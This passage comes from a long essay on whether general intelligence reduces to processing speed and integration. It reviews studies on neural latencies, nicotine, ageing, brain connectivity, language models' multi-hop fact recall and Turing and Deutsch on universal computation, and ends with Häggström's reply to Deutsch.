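Schubert and colleagues got a far higher figure in 2017. They recorded the brain activity of 122 adults aged 18 to 60 during three simple tasks, in two sessions about eight months apart. Reaction speed correlated at 0.43 with general intelligence. The latencies of later brain responses correlated with it at −0.89, so they shared about 80% of their variation with intelligence. For early sensory responses the correlation was +0.33, so more intelligent participants tended to be slightly slower at that stage. This counts against the idea that intelligent people's brains are faster at every stage.

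Much of the gap between 0.24 and 0.89 is statistical. A single latency is a poor measure of a person, because it contains a lot of noise and depends on the task. Schubert and colleagues therefore estimated what each person's latencies had in common across tasks and sessions, and correlated that with what their intelligence scores had in common. The two kinds of correlation are related roughly by

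observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(share of the measurement that reflects the stable trait).

In *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023) estimated that share at about a quarter for a single latency. An underlying correlation of −0.89 would then appear as about −0.45 (−0.89 × √0.25), and measurement error in the intelligence test would weaken it further.

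Corrections like this also magnify chance errors. The 2023 study repeated the experiment with 148 new participants and analysed the recordings in several ways. In all the analyses that allowed for a general speed factor, the correlation fell between −0.49 and −0.78, with an average of −0.59, or 35% of the variation. Schubert and colleagues now think −0.89 was probably an overestimate, since correlations of that size are extremely rare in research on individual differences. The 2017 figure may also be partly circular, because one of the intelligence tests included a score for processing speed. But −0.59 is still a strong correlation, and the human-differences claim would be hard to defend without it.

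### Is drift rate a measure of speed?

Drift rate also correlates strongly with intelligence. In *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, Schubert and Frischkorn (2020) cite correlations from 0.60 to 0.90. They conclude that more intelligent people take up information faster but do not perceive or move faster. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) combined drift rates from five tasks into one factor, which correlated with every other ability factor in the study.

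*The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* (Weigard, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "faster". It uses a different model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. Suppose Anna gathers 3 units of evidence per second for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, while Ben gathers 4 and 3. Ben is faster overall, with an average of 3.5 against Anna's 2. But Anna's evidence favours the right answer by 2 units per second and Ben's by only 1, so Anna will make fewer mistakes.

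Drift rate tracked Anna's kind of advantage much more closely than Ben's. Weigard and colleagues compared the efficiency and speed of evidence gathering with scores on a broad set of cognitive tests, using data from over 10,000 people who had to say whether each picture matched the one shown two before it. Efficiency explained about 20% of the variation in overall ability, and speed explained less than 1%. When people only had to recognise a fixed picture, efficiency explained 5% in one sample and 15% in the other, and speed again explained almost nothing.

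These results depend on whether the model fairly describes how people decide, though it fitted the data well. Neither quantity is quite what a speed-up would change. If everything in Ben's decision ran twice as fast, including the random fluctuations, he would answer in half the time and make the same number of mistakes. So the high correlations for drift rate are not good evidence about speed. The brain latencies are better evidence because they are at least measured in milliseconds.

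### Speeding people up with nicotine

To find out whether speed causes intelligence, someone has to change people's speed and see what happens. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, did this with nicotine, which participants absorbed through the skin. The 47 participants took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo. The design was double-blind, so neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. Speed was tested with a memory task, in which people see a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. An account of the same experiment by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, in *Faster equals smarter?*, gives these results:

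| Outcome | F(1,43) | p | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 5.29 | .026 | .08 |
| P3 latency | 7.32 | .010 | .12 |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | .078 | .05 |

F compares the difference between the two conditions with the unexplained variation, and ω² estimates the share of variation due to nicotine. Nicotine shortened both reaction times and P3 latencies, but its effect on test scores was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < .05. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

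It is hard to draw so strong a conclusion from p = .078. The ω² for test scores was not far below the one for reaction time, and nobody doubts that reaction times changed. The square root of F is 1.80, and dividing it by √47 gives a change of about 0.26 standard deviations of the individual changes between sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.56. F is the same whether scores went up or down, so we can't tell from F alone which theory the trend favours.

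The experiment was probably also too small. Suppose nicotine took 20 milliseconds off each response. In the 2017 study, times on the three-digit version of this task had a standard deviation of 167 milliseconds, so 20 milliseconds is about 0.12 standard deviations. If the whole of the −0.59 correlation were causal, we should expect a gain of

0.12 × 0.59 × 15 ≈ 1.1 IQ points.

People's scores vary from one session to the next by more than that. If the correlation between sessions is 0.85, individual changes have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the average change across 47 people has a standard error of 1.2 points. An experiment like this would detect a one-point gain about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 500 people. The 20 milliseconds is only a guess, but it would be surprising if a nicotine patch produced a speed gain several times larger.

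A clear gain in scores would also have been hard to interpret, because nicotine does more than speed people up. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* combined 41 placebo-controlled studies and found small to moderate benefits for fine movement, attention and memory, including short-term memory accuracy. Nicotine may not even speed up perception. In *Prompt but inefficient*, Vangkilde, Bundesen and Coull gave 24 non-smokers an accuracy test with no time pressure. According to Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability*, the participants processed about 55 visual elements per second with nicotine and 70 without, although nicotine makes people answer sooner.

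An older experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, had the opposite result to the one by Schubert and colleagues. Participants scored significantly higher on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, in a session where they smoked. But people know whether they have just smoked a cigarette, and regular smokers may do badly without one.

### Higher scorers take longer over hard problems

Most speed tests use questions that anyone would get right with enough time. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) studied harder questions, using data from 1,176 young adults who had taken a 24-question test with no time limit. Each question asks for the missing piece of a pattern. People who got more questions right also took longer over their correct answers.

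This could be because the questions get harder and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers see more of the hard questions. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each question separately. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight questions and slower on the other sixteen.

This doesn't show that their brains ran more slowly. Under T = N / r, someone with a higher r can still take longer if they take enough extra steps, such as testing a second rule before settling on the first. Guessing may also contribute. Someone who gives up on a hard question and guesses correctly will appear in the data as having solved it quickly, and weaker reasoners probably do this more often.

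In the same data, simple speed was only weakly related to untimed reasoning. Scores on the pattern test had a correlation of 0.16 with one speed test and 0.23 with another that also required switching between rules, which amounts to 3% and 5% of the variation. The two speed tests had higher correlations, 0.25 and 0.43, with general intelligence, which Schirner and colleagues estimated from a wider set of tests. Time limits can change what a reasoning test measures. Schubert and Frischkorn cite evidence that under extreme time pressure, intelligence scores become almost the same as working memory capacity.

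Schirner and colleagues also built a computer model to explain why slower might be better. For each of 650 participants, they simulated 379 brain regions, connected according to a scan of that person's white matter, the fibres that carry signals across the brain. They then adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until the simulated activity matched the person's own. Finally, they connected each simulated brain to a small decision circuit, in which two groups of cells compete and the winner suppresses the loser.

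When the inputs to this circuit were weaker and more synchronised, the competition lasted longer, so the circuit had more time to add up evidence and made fewer errors. With weaker inputs, its working memory was also harder to disrupt with a distracting signal. When the inputs were stronger and less synchronised, one side won quickly, but the result was more often wrong. This faster mode suits easy questions, where there is little evidence to weigh and a longer competition would waste time.

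The model is a plausible account of a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but it explains little about any one person. Across individuals, the synchrony of the simulated inputs correlated at 0.13 with the time people took to answer correctly. Correlations of around 0.7 appear only after averaging people into groups, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Schirner and colleagues say that the mechanism may be one of infinitely many that would fit the data.

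### Does slowing explain cognitive ageing?

Older people react more slowly and do worse on many reasoning and memory tests. In 1996 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse argued that the slowing causes much of the decline in reasoning and memory. He proposed two mechanisms. If the early steps of a task take too long, a person runs out of time for the later ones. And if thinking is slow enough, the results of early steps fade from memory before the person needs them. The second mechanism would apply even in an untimed test.

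Salthouse's main evidence was that age differences in reasoning shrink a great deal once researchers control for speed. This would happen if slowing caused the differences, but it could also happen if slowing were only a good marker of an ageing brain, just as controlling for grey hair would shrink them.

The diffusion model let researchers ask which part of a response slows with age. Some studies found lower drift rates in older adults, some found no difference and some found higher ones, which prompted the meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence across Different* reports no correlation between age and drift rate in most of its tasks. When its analysis allowed for a curve, drift rate rose from age 18 to about 30 and then declined until about 60, so comparing 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds could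 easily miss the change. In *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* (2026), age correlated at 0.33 to 0.39 with non-decision time, the time for perceiving the signal and making the movement, but only at about −0.19 with drift rate.

Schubert and colleagues (2023) also report that older adults lose points on timed intelligence tests because they perceive and respond more slowly, not because they take up information more slowly. This weakens ageing as evidence for the human-differences claim, because perceiving and responding are the parts of reaction time least related to intelligence. But it doesn't completely refute Salthouse. Drift rate does seem to fall somewhat in later life, and the simple choices in these experiments put little strain on memory, so they hardly test his second mechanism.

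### What causes what?

Speed may cause ability, and the best evidence for this comes from children. Schubert and Frischkorn describe studies that followed children over time and found that improvements in white matter came with faster processing, followed by larger working memory and then better reasoning. We'd expect that order if Salthouse's second mechanism worked in reverse as children grow up. But these studies observed children without changing their speed. Schirner and colleagues point out that people who train on speed tests get faster but don't improve on tests they haven't practised.

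Ability may also cause speed. Someone who understands a task sooner, ignores distractions and finds a good way to do it will respond faster, even if each mental step takes as long as anyone else's. Over a lifetime, more able people may look after their health better, which could help them stay fast. In 2009 Ian Deary and colleagues published a study of people tested at 56 and again at 69. Ability at 56 predicted speed at 69, but speed at 56 did little to predict ability at 69.

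Alternatively, some third property could make people both faster and better at reasoning. General health is an obvious candidate. Schirner and colleagues note that reaction time predicts death better than blood pressure or obesity does, presumably because poor health both slows people's reactions and shortens their lives. Schubert and Frischkorn favour the structure of brain networks, including the quality of the white matter. Mashburn and colleagues favour attention, arguing that people who can keep their mind on a task will be both quicker and better at reasoning.

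The evidence for attention depends heavily on the tests used. Mashburn and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which attention predicted reasoning and speed did not, and a 2019 study in which the reverse was true. The first measured speed by having people compare and copy symbols, while the second used reaction times from computer tasks, some of which were designed to test attention. Genetics doesn't settle the question either, but *Cognitive processing speed and accuracy are intrinsically different in genetic architecture* found two distinct genetic factors behind 14 cognitive traits, one for speed and one for accuracy. A single factor would be more natural if speed were the whole explanation.

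These explanations can all be partly true. For instance, better white matter could make a child faster, and that speed could then help their working memory. Most of the correlation probably comes from a third property that affects both speed and reasoning, mainly because the early brain responses aren't faster in more intelligent people and simple speed predicts untimed reasoning poorly. The evidence against a smaller causal role for speed is weak, because the only experiment that tried to isolate it was very unlikely to detect one.

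### From tens of percent to a thousandfold

Even if the correlation were entirely causal, we could infer little from it about a mind that ran a thousand times faster. In the 2017 study, the average time in the two-choice task was 383 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 58. Someone one standard deviation faster than average was therefore 1.36 times as fast as someone one standard deviation slower. In the most demanding memory task, the ratio was 1.74. Both ratios are less than a doubling, while a thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings.

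Suppose that the correlation of 0.43 between reaction speed and intelligence were entirely causal, so that being one standard deviation faster added about 6.5 IQ points. We could then try to calculate the effect of a thousandfold speed-up, but the answer depends on what we assume IQ is proportional to:

| IQ rises in proportion to | Predicted gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| milliseconds saved | about 43 |
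| the logarithm of speed | about 290 |
| responses per second | over 40,000 |

We couldn't determine which row to use by testing ordinary people, because the three assumptions give nearly the same predictions for differences of 15%. The last row is absurd, and the first two aren't much better, since IQ only ranks people against other people.

Quick people may also have better white matter or steadier attention, and running an average person's brain faster would supply neither.

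## What does integration add to speed?

People with better white matter may reason well because their brains are more integrated, meaning that distant parts work well together, even if no single part works faster.

The brain has many parts to integrate, and some of them do a single job. The online essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* gives the example of people who can't recognise faces but can still tell other objects apart, and of a very few who have the opposite problem. No part of the brain is specialised for filling in tax returns, so people do it with parts that evolved for other jobs.

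### How the brain might combine its parts

*The Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory (P-FIT) of intelligence* (Jung and Haier, 2007) reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and linked differences in intelligence to differences in a network mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and the upper back of the brain. Roughly, areas further back process what a person sees and hears, parietal areas work out how the pieces relate, and frontal areas test possible answers. To continue the series 2, 6, 12, 20, for example, someone has to recognise the digits, notice that the gaps are 4, 6 and 8, and test the idea that the next gap is 10. On this theory, people reason well when these particular areas, and the white matter connecting them, work well together.

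The psychologist Aron Barbey thinks this is too local. In *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017), he attributes general intelligence to the layout of the whole brain's network and how readily that network reorganises itself. He describes the layout as a "small world", in which regions connect densely to their neighbours and a few long links keep the path between any two regions short. Similarly, if one person in a close-knit village has a cousin in the capital, everyone in the village is only a few introductions away from it. Barbey expects weak long-range connections to be especially important. According to Petrova's *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* (2026), these connections take less energy to maintain than strong ones, and the brain can adjust them more easily when it meets a new problem.

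Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is a theory of consciousness, but it also describes how integration might happen from moment to moment. Many specialised processes run at once and compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's content to all the others. Someone who smells burning while reading can remember the toast, call out and get up, because memory, speech and movement all receive the same information. The workspace holds very little at a time, so speeding up a mind would produce more broadcasts per second without fitting more into each one.

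In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, tested some of the theory's predictions on 256 people, with mixed results. The frontal cortex carried less detail about what people saw than the theory predicted, and the burst of activity it predicted when an image disappeared was mostly missing.

### How well do brain scans predict intelligence?

If integration explains much of why some people reason better than others, a map of someone's brain connections should predict their score on the g factor. To test this, researchers usually fit a statistical model to one group of people and try it on others. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) mapped the white matter of 38,824 people and held out 18,642 of them for testing. *Choosing explanation over performance* (Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues,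 2024) used functional connectivity, a measure of which brain regions' activity rises and falls together. *Multimodal MRI marker of cognition* (Buianova, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) and *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* (Buianova and Pat, 2026) combined both kinds of map with measurements of brain anatomy.

| Study | People | Predictor | Variation in g explained |
|---|---|---|---|
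| Buchanan and colleagues | 18,642 | White matter connections | 7% |
| Thiele and colleagues | 610 | Functional connectivity | 10% |
| Buianova and colleagues | over 14,000 | Functional connectivity at rest | 10.5% |
| Buianova and colleagues | over 14,000 | All brain scans | 15.9% |
| Buianova and Pat | over 30,000 | All brain scans | 23% |

*Transdiagnostic connectome signatures from resting-state fMRI predict individual-level intellectual capacity* reports a higher figure, 31% of the variation in IQ among 1,721 people from several diagnostic groups. Such a mixed sample may well have a wider range of ability, which would make prediction easier.

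Most of these figures are probably too low, because the largest samples took short, unsupervised touchscreen tests that measure g imprecisely. But much of what the scans measure may be brain size rather than integration. The best predictor of g that Buchanan and colleagues found, the number of fibres their software traced between regions, had a correlation of 0.80 with total brain volume. When they corrected for the size of the regions, the average association between a region's connections and g fell from 0.10 to 0.03. In earlier studies, brain volume had a correlation of about 0.3 with g, so it might predict g about as well as a map of 818 connections. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that larger brains may help people reason because they contain more long-range wiring. This is possible, but their data can't distinguish it from other benefits of size.

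Health and age may also contribute to the link between brain scans and g. Buianova and Pat explained 16% of the variation in g using only body measurements, such as height, lung function and thigh muscle fat. These traits play no direct part in reasoning, so the measurements must reflect something else, such as ageing, that also affects the brain. About 85% of what the body measurements predicted overlapped with what the brain scans predicted, so some of the 23% that the scans explained probably has the same origin.

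The scans support Barbey's view that the relevant connections are spread widely. Thiele and colleagues could leave out any one of seven brain networks without making their predictions significantly worse. Connections among the regions named by the parieto-frontal theory and two similar theories often predicted better than connections among random regions, but worse than connections across the whole brain. Anderson and Barbey's *Investigating cognitive neuroscience theories of human intelligence*, a study of 297 people, also found that whole-brain connectivity predicted g best.

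It is much less clear that a brain with more integration overall is more intelligent. In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), Ramsey Wilcox, Barbey and colleagues studied 831 young adults and found that higher g was associated with a more small-world layout, weak long-range connections, and regions that can push the brain into hard-to-reach states of activity. But in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* (2026), Ng, Feusner and Hawco found that measures of this kind of control overlap too much to be matched to separate kinds of intelligence.

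The same month, *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) described a study of 5,937 children and 847 adults by Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues. The researchers tested nine whole-brain measures, including small-worldness and efficiency (how easily signals can cross the network), and none had a meaningful relationship with g. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, which used four data sets with over 2,000 people in total, reports no link with efficiency or small-worldness either.

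Wilcox and colleagues studied 831 adults and Molloy and colleagues studied 847, all from the same project. The two groups must overlap a good deal, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Wilcox and colleagues combined white matter and brain activity into one network, while Molloy and colleagues used activity alone. If a brain's overall integration depends this much on how researchers construct its network, they haven't yet found a single quantity that someone could increase.

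Molloy and colleagues did find associations with intelligence in individual regions, and most of the pattern in the children also appeared in the adults. Stronger connections to a region's own community went with higher intelligence in the temporal poles and the cerebellum, but with lower intelligence in the striatum. If these correlations reflect causes, strengthening every connection would help in some regions and do harm in others.

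### Is the g factor a single property?

All these studies try to predict g, but g may not correspond to any one property of the brain. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed an alternative called mutualism, in which abilities strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can read harder books, learn from them how to follow arguments, and use that skill to guess what new words mean.

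For two abilities, the model settles at

x = K₁ + m·y and y = K₂ + m·x.

Here x and y are the final levels of the two abilities, K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would have reached alone, and m is how much each helps the other. Suppose K₁ and K₂ have equal variance across people and are uncorrelated. Then the correlation between x and y is 2m / (1 + m²), which is 0.38 if m is 0.2. Tests of many abilities that help each other in this way would produce a g factor, though nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

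Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, attributes g to overlap in the mental processes that different tests use. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown a century earlier how this could work. Suppose A, B and C are unrelated processes of equal importance. One test uses A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. Scores on any two tests will correlate at 0.5, even though no process is used in all three.

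Kovacs and Conway think the processes shared by the most tests are executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. They add that strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in another. For example, someone with strong spatial ability will still fail a spatial puzzle if they lose track of the question. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on nearly every test.

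In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman also considers it very unlikely that g comes from a single process. He and his colleagues gave people 70 if-then reasoning problems and found that g was related to how accurately they reasoned but not significantly to how fast.

The explanations all predict the same correlations among test scores, so those correlations can't show which one is right. Mutualism has some support from a 2017 study by Rogier Kievit and colleagues, who tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. People with better vocabularies at the start improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners improved more in vocabulary. If mutualism is right, good integration may be partly a result of years of learning, and faster thinking would produce it only if the person also had something to learn from.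 Process overlap theory fits the reduction better, because it implies that better attention and working memory would help with almost everything.

### Relating four variables at once

In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues measured how many variables people can relate at once. They asked people experienced in reading bar charts to interpret charts of preferences for different cakes. With two variables, the question might be whether the preference for fresh cake over frozen is stronger for chocolate than for carrot. With three, it might be whether that difference between chocolate and carrot is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones. Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

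The participants failed because the answer depended on all five variables together, and they could not think about five at once. The charts stayed in view, so they had no need to remember the numbers. An extra hour doesn't obviously help, because more time may not increase how many variables a person can consider together.

Halford describes two ways around the limit. The first is to combine several variables into one, as when a physics student thinks about speed instead of distance and time. This frees up room for other variables, but while the student treats speed as a single thing, they can't see how it depends on distance. The second is to split the problem into steps. For example, five variables with two settings each give a chart of 32 bars. To find out whether all five interact, someone can add up the heights of the bars, subtracting those for which an odd number of variables are at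 their second setting. If the total isn't zero, they interact. A schoolchild could do this with a pencil in a few minutes without understanding the relation.

When a problem has too many variables for a person to relate at once, more time helps if the person knows a way to split the problem up or can discover one. A mind that could relate eight variables at once would not need to split up a problem with five, and might notice patterns that people see only after someone has invented the right notation. A faster human would have to find a way to split up each problem to match that mind.

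### A thousand facts in one head

Someone who knows 1,000 facts can compare 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of them. If ten specialists know 100 different facts each, every specialist can compare 4,950 pairs, which makes 49,500 for the group. The other 450,000 pairs, or 90%, are split between two specialists. The loss is even greater for combinations of three facts, since one person who knows all 1,000 facts has 166 million and the ten specialists have 1.6 million between them. If a problem can only be solved with a pair that is split between two specialists, N in the formula T = N / r is infinite for both of them, so thinking faster won't help either one.

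At ten seconds per fact, the specialists could tell each other all 1,000 facts in under three hours. But real specialists know much more than 100 facts each. If they knew 100,000 each, sharing them all would take about 350 eight-hour days, and each specialist would then have to remember a million facts.

Having all the facts in one head also creates a problem, since most pairs of facts are useless. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs. Checking one pair per second would take 139 hours, or about eight minutes with a thousandfold speed-up. But a million facts make about 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly 16,000 years, or 16 years with the same speed-up. A mind with that much knowledge needs some way to choose which pairs to check.

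Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for two sets of papers that did not cite each other but had an intermediate topic in common. In 1986 he applied this method to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold because small blood vessels close. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and their platelets unusually sticky. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Swanson, who had no medical training, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A placebo-controlled trial of 32 patients in 1989 found that it helped those who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

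In 1988 Swanson listed eleven such connections between magnesium and migraine, two subjects whose literatures had also developed almost separately. For example, magnesium affects how readily blood vessels go into spasm, and researchers suspected that these spasms played a part in migraine. Later trials gave mixed results. In one from 1996 with 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo, but another trial that year found no benefit.

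Swanson knew less about Raynaud's and migraine than the specialists did. The same medical libraries had held both sets of papers for years, so having the facts in one place wasn't enough; someone also had to look for what they had in common.

### Combining facts in language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, store more facts than any person knows, so they are a good test of how much it helps to have facts in one place. Early results were discouraging. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the child only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models could answer in both directions when the original statement was in the prompt, so they could make the inference but could recall the stored fact in only one direction.

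Ofir Press and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 on two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. For example, working out which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death requires the facts that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. The models failed about 40% of the two-hop questions for which they could answer both parts separately, and larger versions did little better. The models improved when they could write down the intermediate fact.

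Writing helps because a model passes the text through a fixed series of layers for each word it produces. To answer without writing anything down first, it has to find Tesla's age in the early layers and use it to find the element in the later ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often find the intermediate fact but that the later layers don't use it. If the model writes "86" first, it can start again from the first layer with the number already in the text.

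It is hard to test whether a model can combine facts silently, because it may have seen the question and the answer together in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions where this was likely. On the remaining questions, models did far better when the intermediate fact was a country than when it was a year. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a stricter test that trained models on invented facts. The models could not silently combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. When they could write out their reasoning, they combined two invented facts with high accuracy.

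Two papers suggest that models have to learn to combine facts silently. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that small models can learn to do this, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put both facts in the prompt and found that large models did no better than guessing when distracting statements were added. They then trained a three-layer model on the task. Its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time, then suddenly rose to 100% when it learned to ignore the distractions.

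By January 2026, the largest models had become much better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on facts they already knew, with no written reasoning:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model tested did much better than chance with four hops, though newer models may. Progress isn't uniform, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

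The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from adding numbers after the question. For Gemini 3 Pro, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 raised the score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they let the model do more computation in parallel. This is the best evidence that something like integration can be increased, because the model's knowledge and training stay the same. However, the numbers don't add any layers, so the model can't take more steps in a row.

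In the same tests, Opus 4.5 chained two or three facts perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them. So it could follow a chain of facts, but had trouble when it had to recall them from memory.

This is still hard for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). On a very simple two-hop question about birth years, only the largest models reached about 50% accuracy, and their advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The paper points out that the ability to reason silently would still be useful to a model that reasons in writing. A model that can take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps.

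### A quantity or a method?

Some parts of integration are quantities that can increase while a mind's methods stay the same: how many facts it knows, how many variables it can relate at once and how much information passes between its parts. But none of these works quite like speed. Doubling a mind's speed halves the time it needs for every problem it can solve, while doubling the number of facts it knows roughly quadruples the number of pairs of facts, which makes new discoveries possible but also harder to find.

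The rest of integration is method. GPT-3 gave better answers after writing down the intermediate fact, though it knew no more facts and ran no faster. The three-layer model probably learned a procedure when it suddenly went from guessing to perfect accuracy, since a gradual increase in some capacity would more likely have produced gradual improvement.

How much of general intelligence consists of this kind of method depends on how minds work, and *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two possibilities. A mind might have one compact method that works on nearly everything, in which case more speed and memory would help with nearly everything. Or it might be an ensemble of narrow problem-solvers, in which case its generality comes from the procedures that choose among them, create new ones and combine their results. The essay leans towards the ensemble view of human minds, citing the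 brain's specialised regions, but notes that blind people's visual cortex can learn to read Braille, which suggests a more general way of learning.

Defenders of the reduction can fairly count a larger working memory and more accessible knowledge as integration, and predict how much each would help. But knowing which facts to connect is a method, so they can't count that as integration too. Someone who had memorised every medical paper would know more facts than Swanson did, but would still have missed the treatment if they never thought to ask what thick blood had to do with fish oil.

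## Could any general mind understand anything, given enough time?

Someone who never thought to ask about fish oil could still find Swanson's connection by checking every pair of facts in the medical library, if they lived long enough. The in-principle claim is that any general mind could likewise reach any other's results, given enough time and memory. People can probably work out any answer that another mind could, but it is much less certain that they could understand it.

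### A clerk with pencil and paper

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, analysed what such a clerk can do with a pencil and squared paper. He assumed that the clerk uses a finite number of symbols, because an infinite set would include some that look almost identical. He also assumed that the clerk can see only a few squares at once. Nobody can tell a row of fifteen 9s from a row of sixteen at a glance. The clerk also has a finite number of "states of mind", because an infinite number would include some too similar to tell apart.

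Any calculation then breaks down into very small steps. The clerk looks at a square and, depending on the symbol there and their state of mind, changes the symbol or moves to a nearby square. For example, a clerk can add 1 to any whole number by starting at the last digit and following three rules:

| Clerk sees | Clerk writes | Clerk then |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | moves one square left and repeats |
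| any other digit | the next digit up | stops |
| a blank square | 1 | stops |

These rules turn 4,799 into 4,800, and they work just as well on a number with a million digits. Turing pointed out that the clerk could forget the whole job after every step if they left a note explaining how to go on. So a different clerk could do each step without knowing what the calculation was for.

Turing then showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. If someone writes a description of another machine at the start of its tape, this universal machine works out, step by step, what the other machine would do. The ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, is called universality. A person can follow such a description with a pencil, so a patient person with unlimited paper is universal too.

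There are problems that no machine of this kind can solve. Turing proved, for example, that no machine can inspect the description of any other and always determine whether it will ever print a 0. If other minds are also computers, they cannot solve this problem either, so it is not an objection to the in-principle claim.

David Deutsch thinks all minds are computers. In an essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he writes that in the 1980s he proved that a computer can simulate any physical object, which had been only a guess. His proof used a quantum computer, but a person can calculate on paper what a quantum computer would do, though far more slowly. If Deutsch is right, a person could simulate any mind that obeys the laws of physics and copy down its answers.

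If the other mind performs 10^15 simple operations per second, a common rough estimate for the human brain, a clerk who does one operation per second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of its thought. The clerk would also make mistakes but could correct most of them by repeating the work. If they get one step in 1,000 wrong, doing each step three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about three in a million. N in the formula T = N / r is enormous but finite, and the in-principle claim requires only that it be finite.

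### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which is that people could understand anything that can be understood. He was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everything in the world has an explanation.
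2. Human brains and computers are both universal, so neither can carry out a computation that the other can't, given enough time and memory.
3. If people can't grasp an explanation because they lack speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they already do with pencil and paper.
4. If people couldn't grasp an explanation for some other reason, part of the world would be inexplicable. Deutsch regards this as an appeal to the supernatural, and it contradicts step 1.
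5. People are therefore "universal explainers", who can understand any explanation.
6. No mind can do more than that, so a "superhuman" mind could only do the same kind of thinking "faster, and with more working memory", and leave the drudgery to machines.

Step 6 is very close to the claim that intelligence reduces to speed and integration, but Deutsch reaches it without measuring how much speed and memory matter.

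The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, calls the argument silly. By the same reasoning, he writes, he couldn't lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess, because he is a universal explainer. In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he had objected to Deutsch's conclusion that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". Even if people could eventually explain anything, he argued, they have many shortcomings now, and a difference in military power would certainly be important because robots might exterminate them in the meantime.

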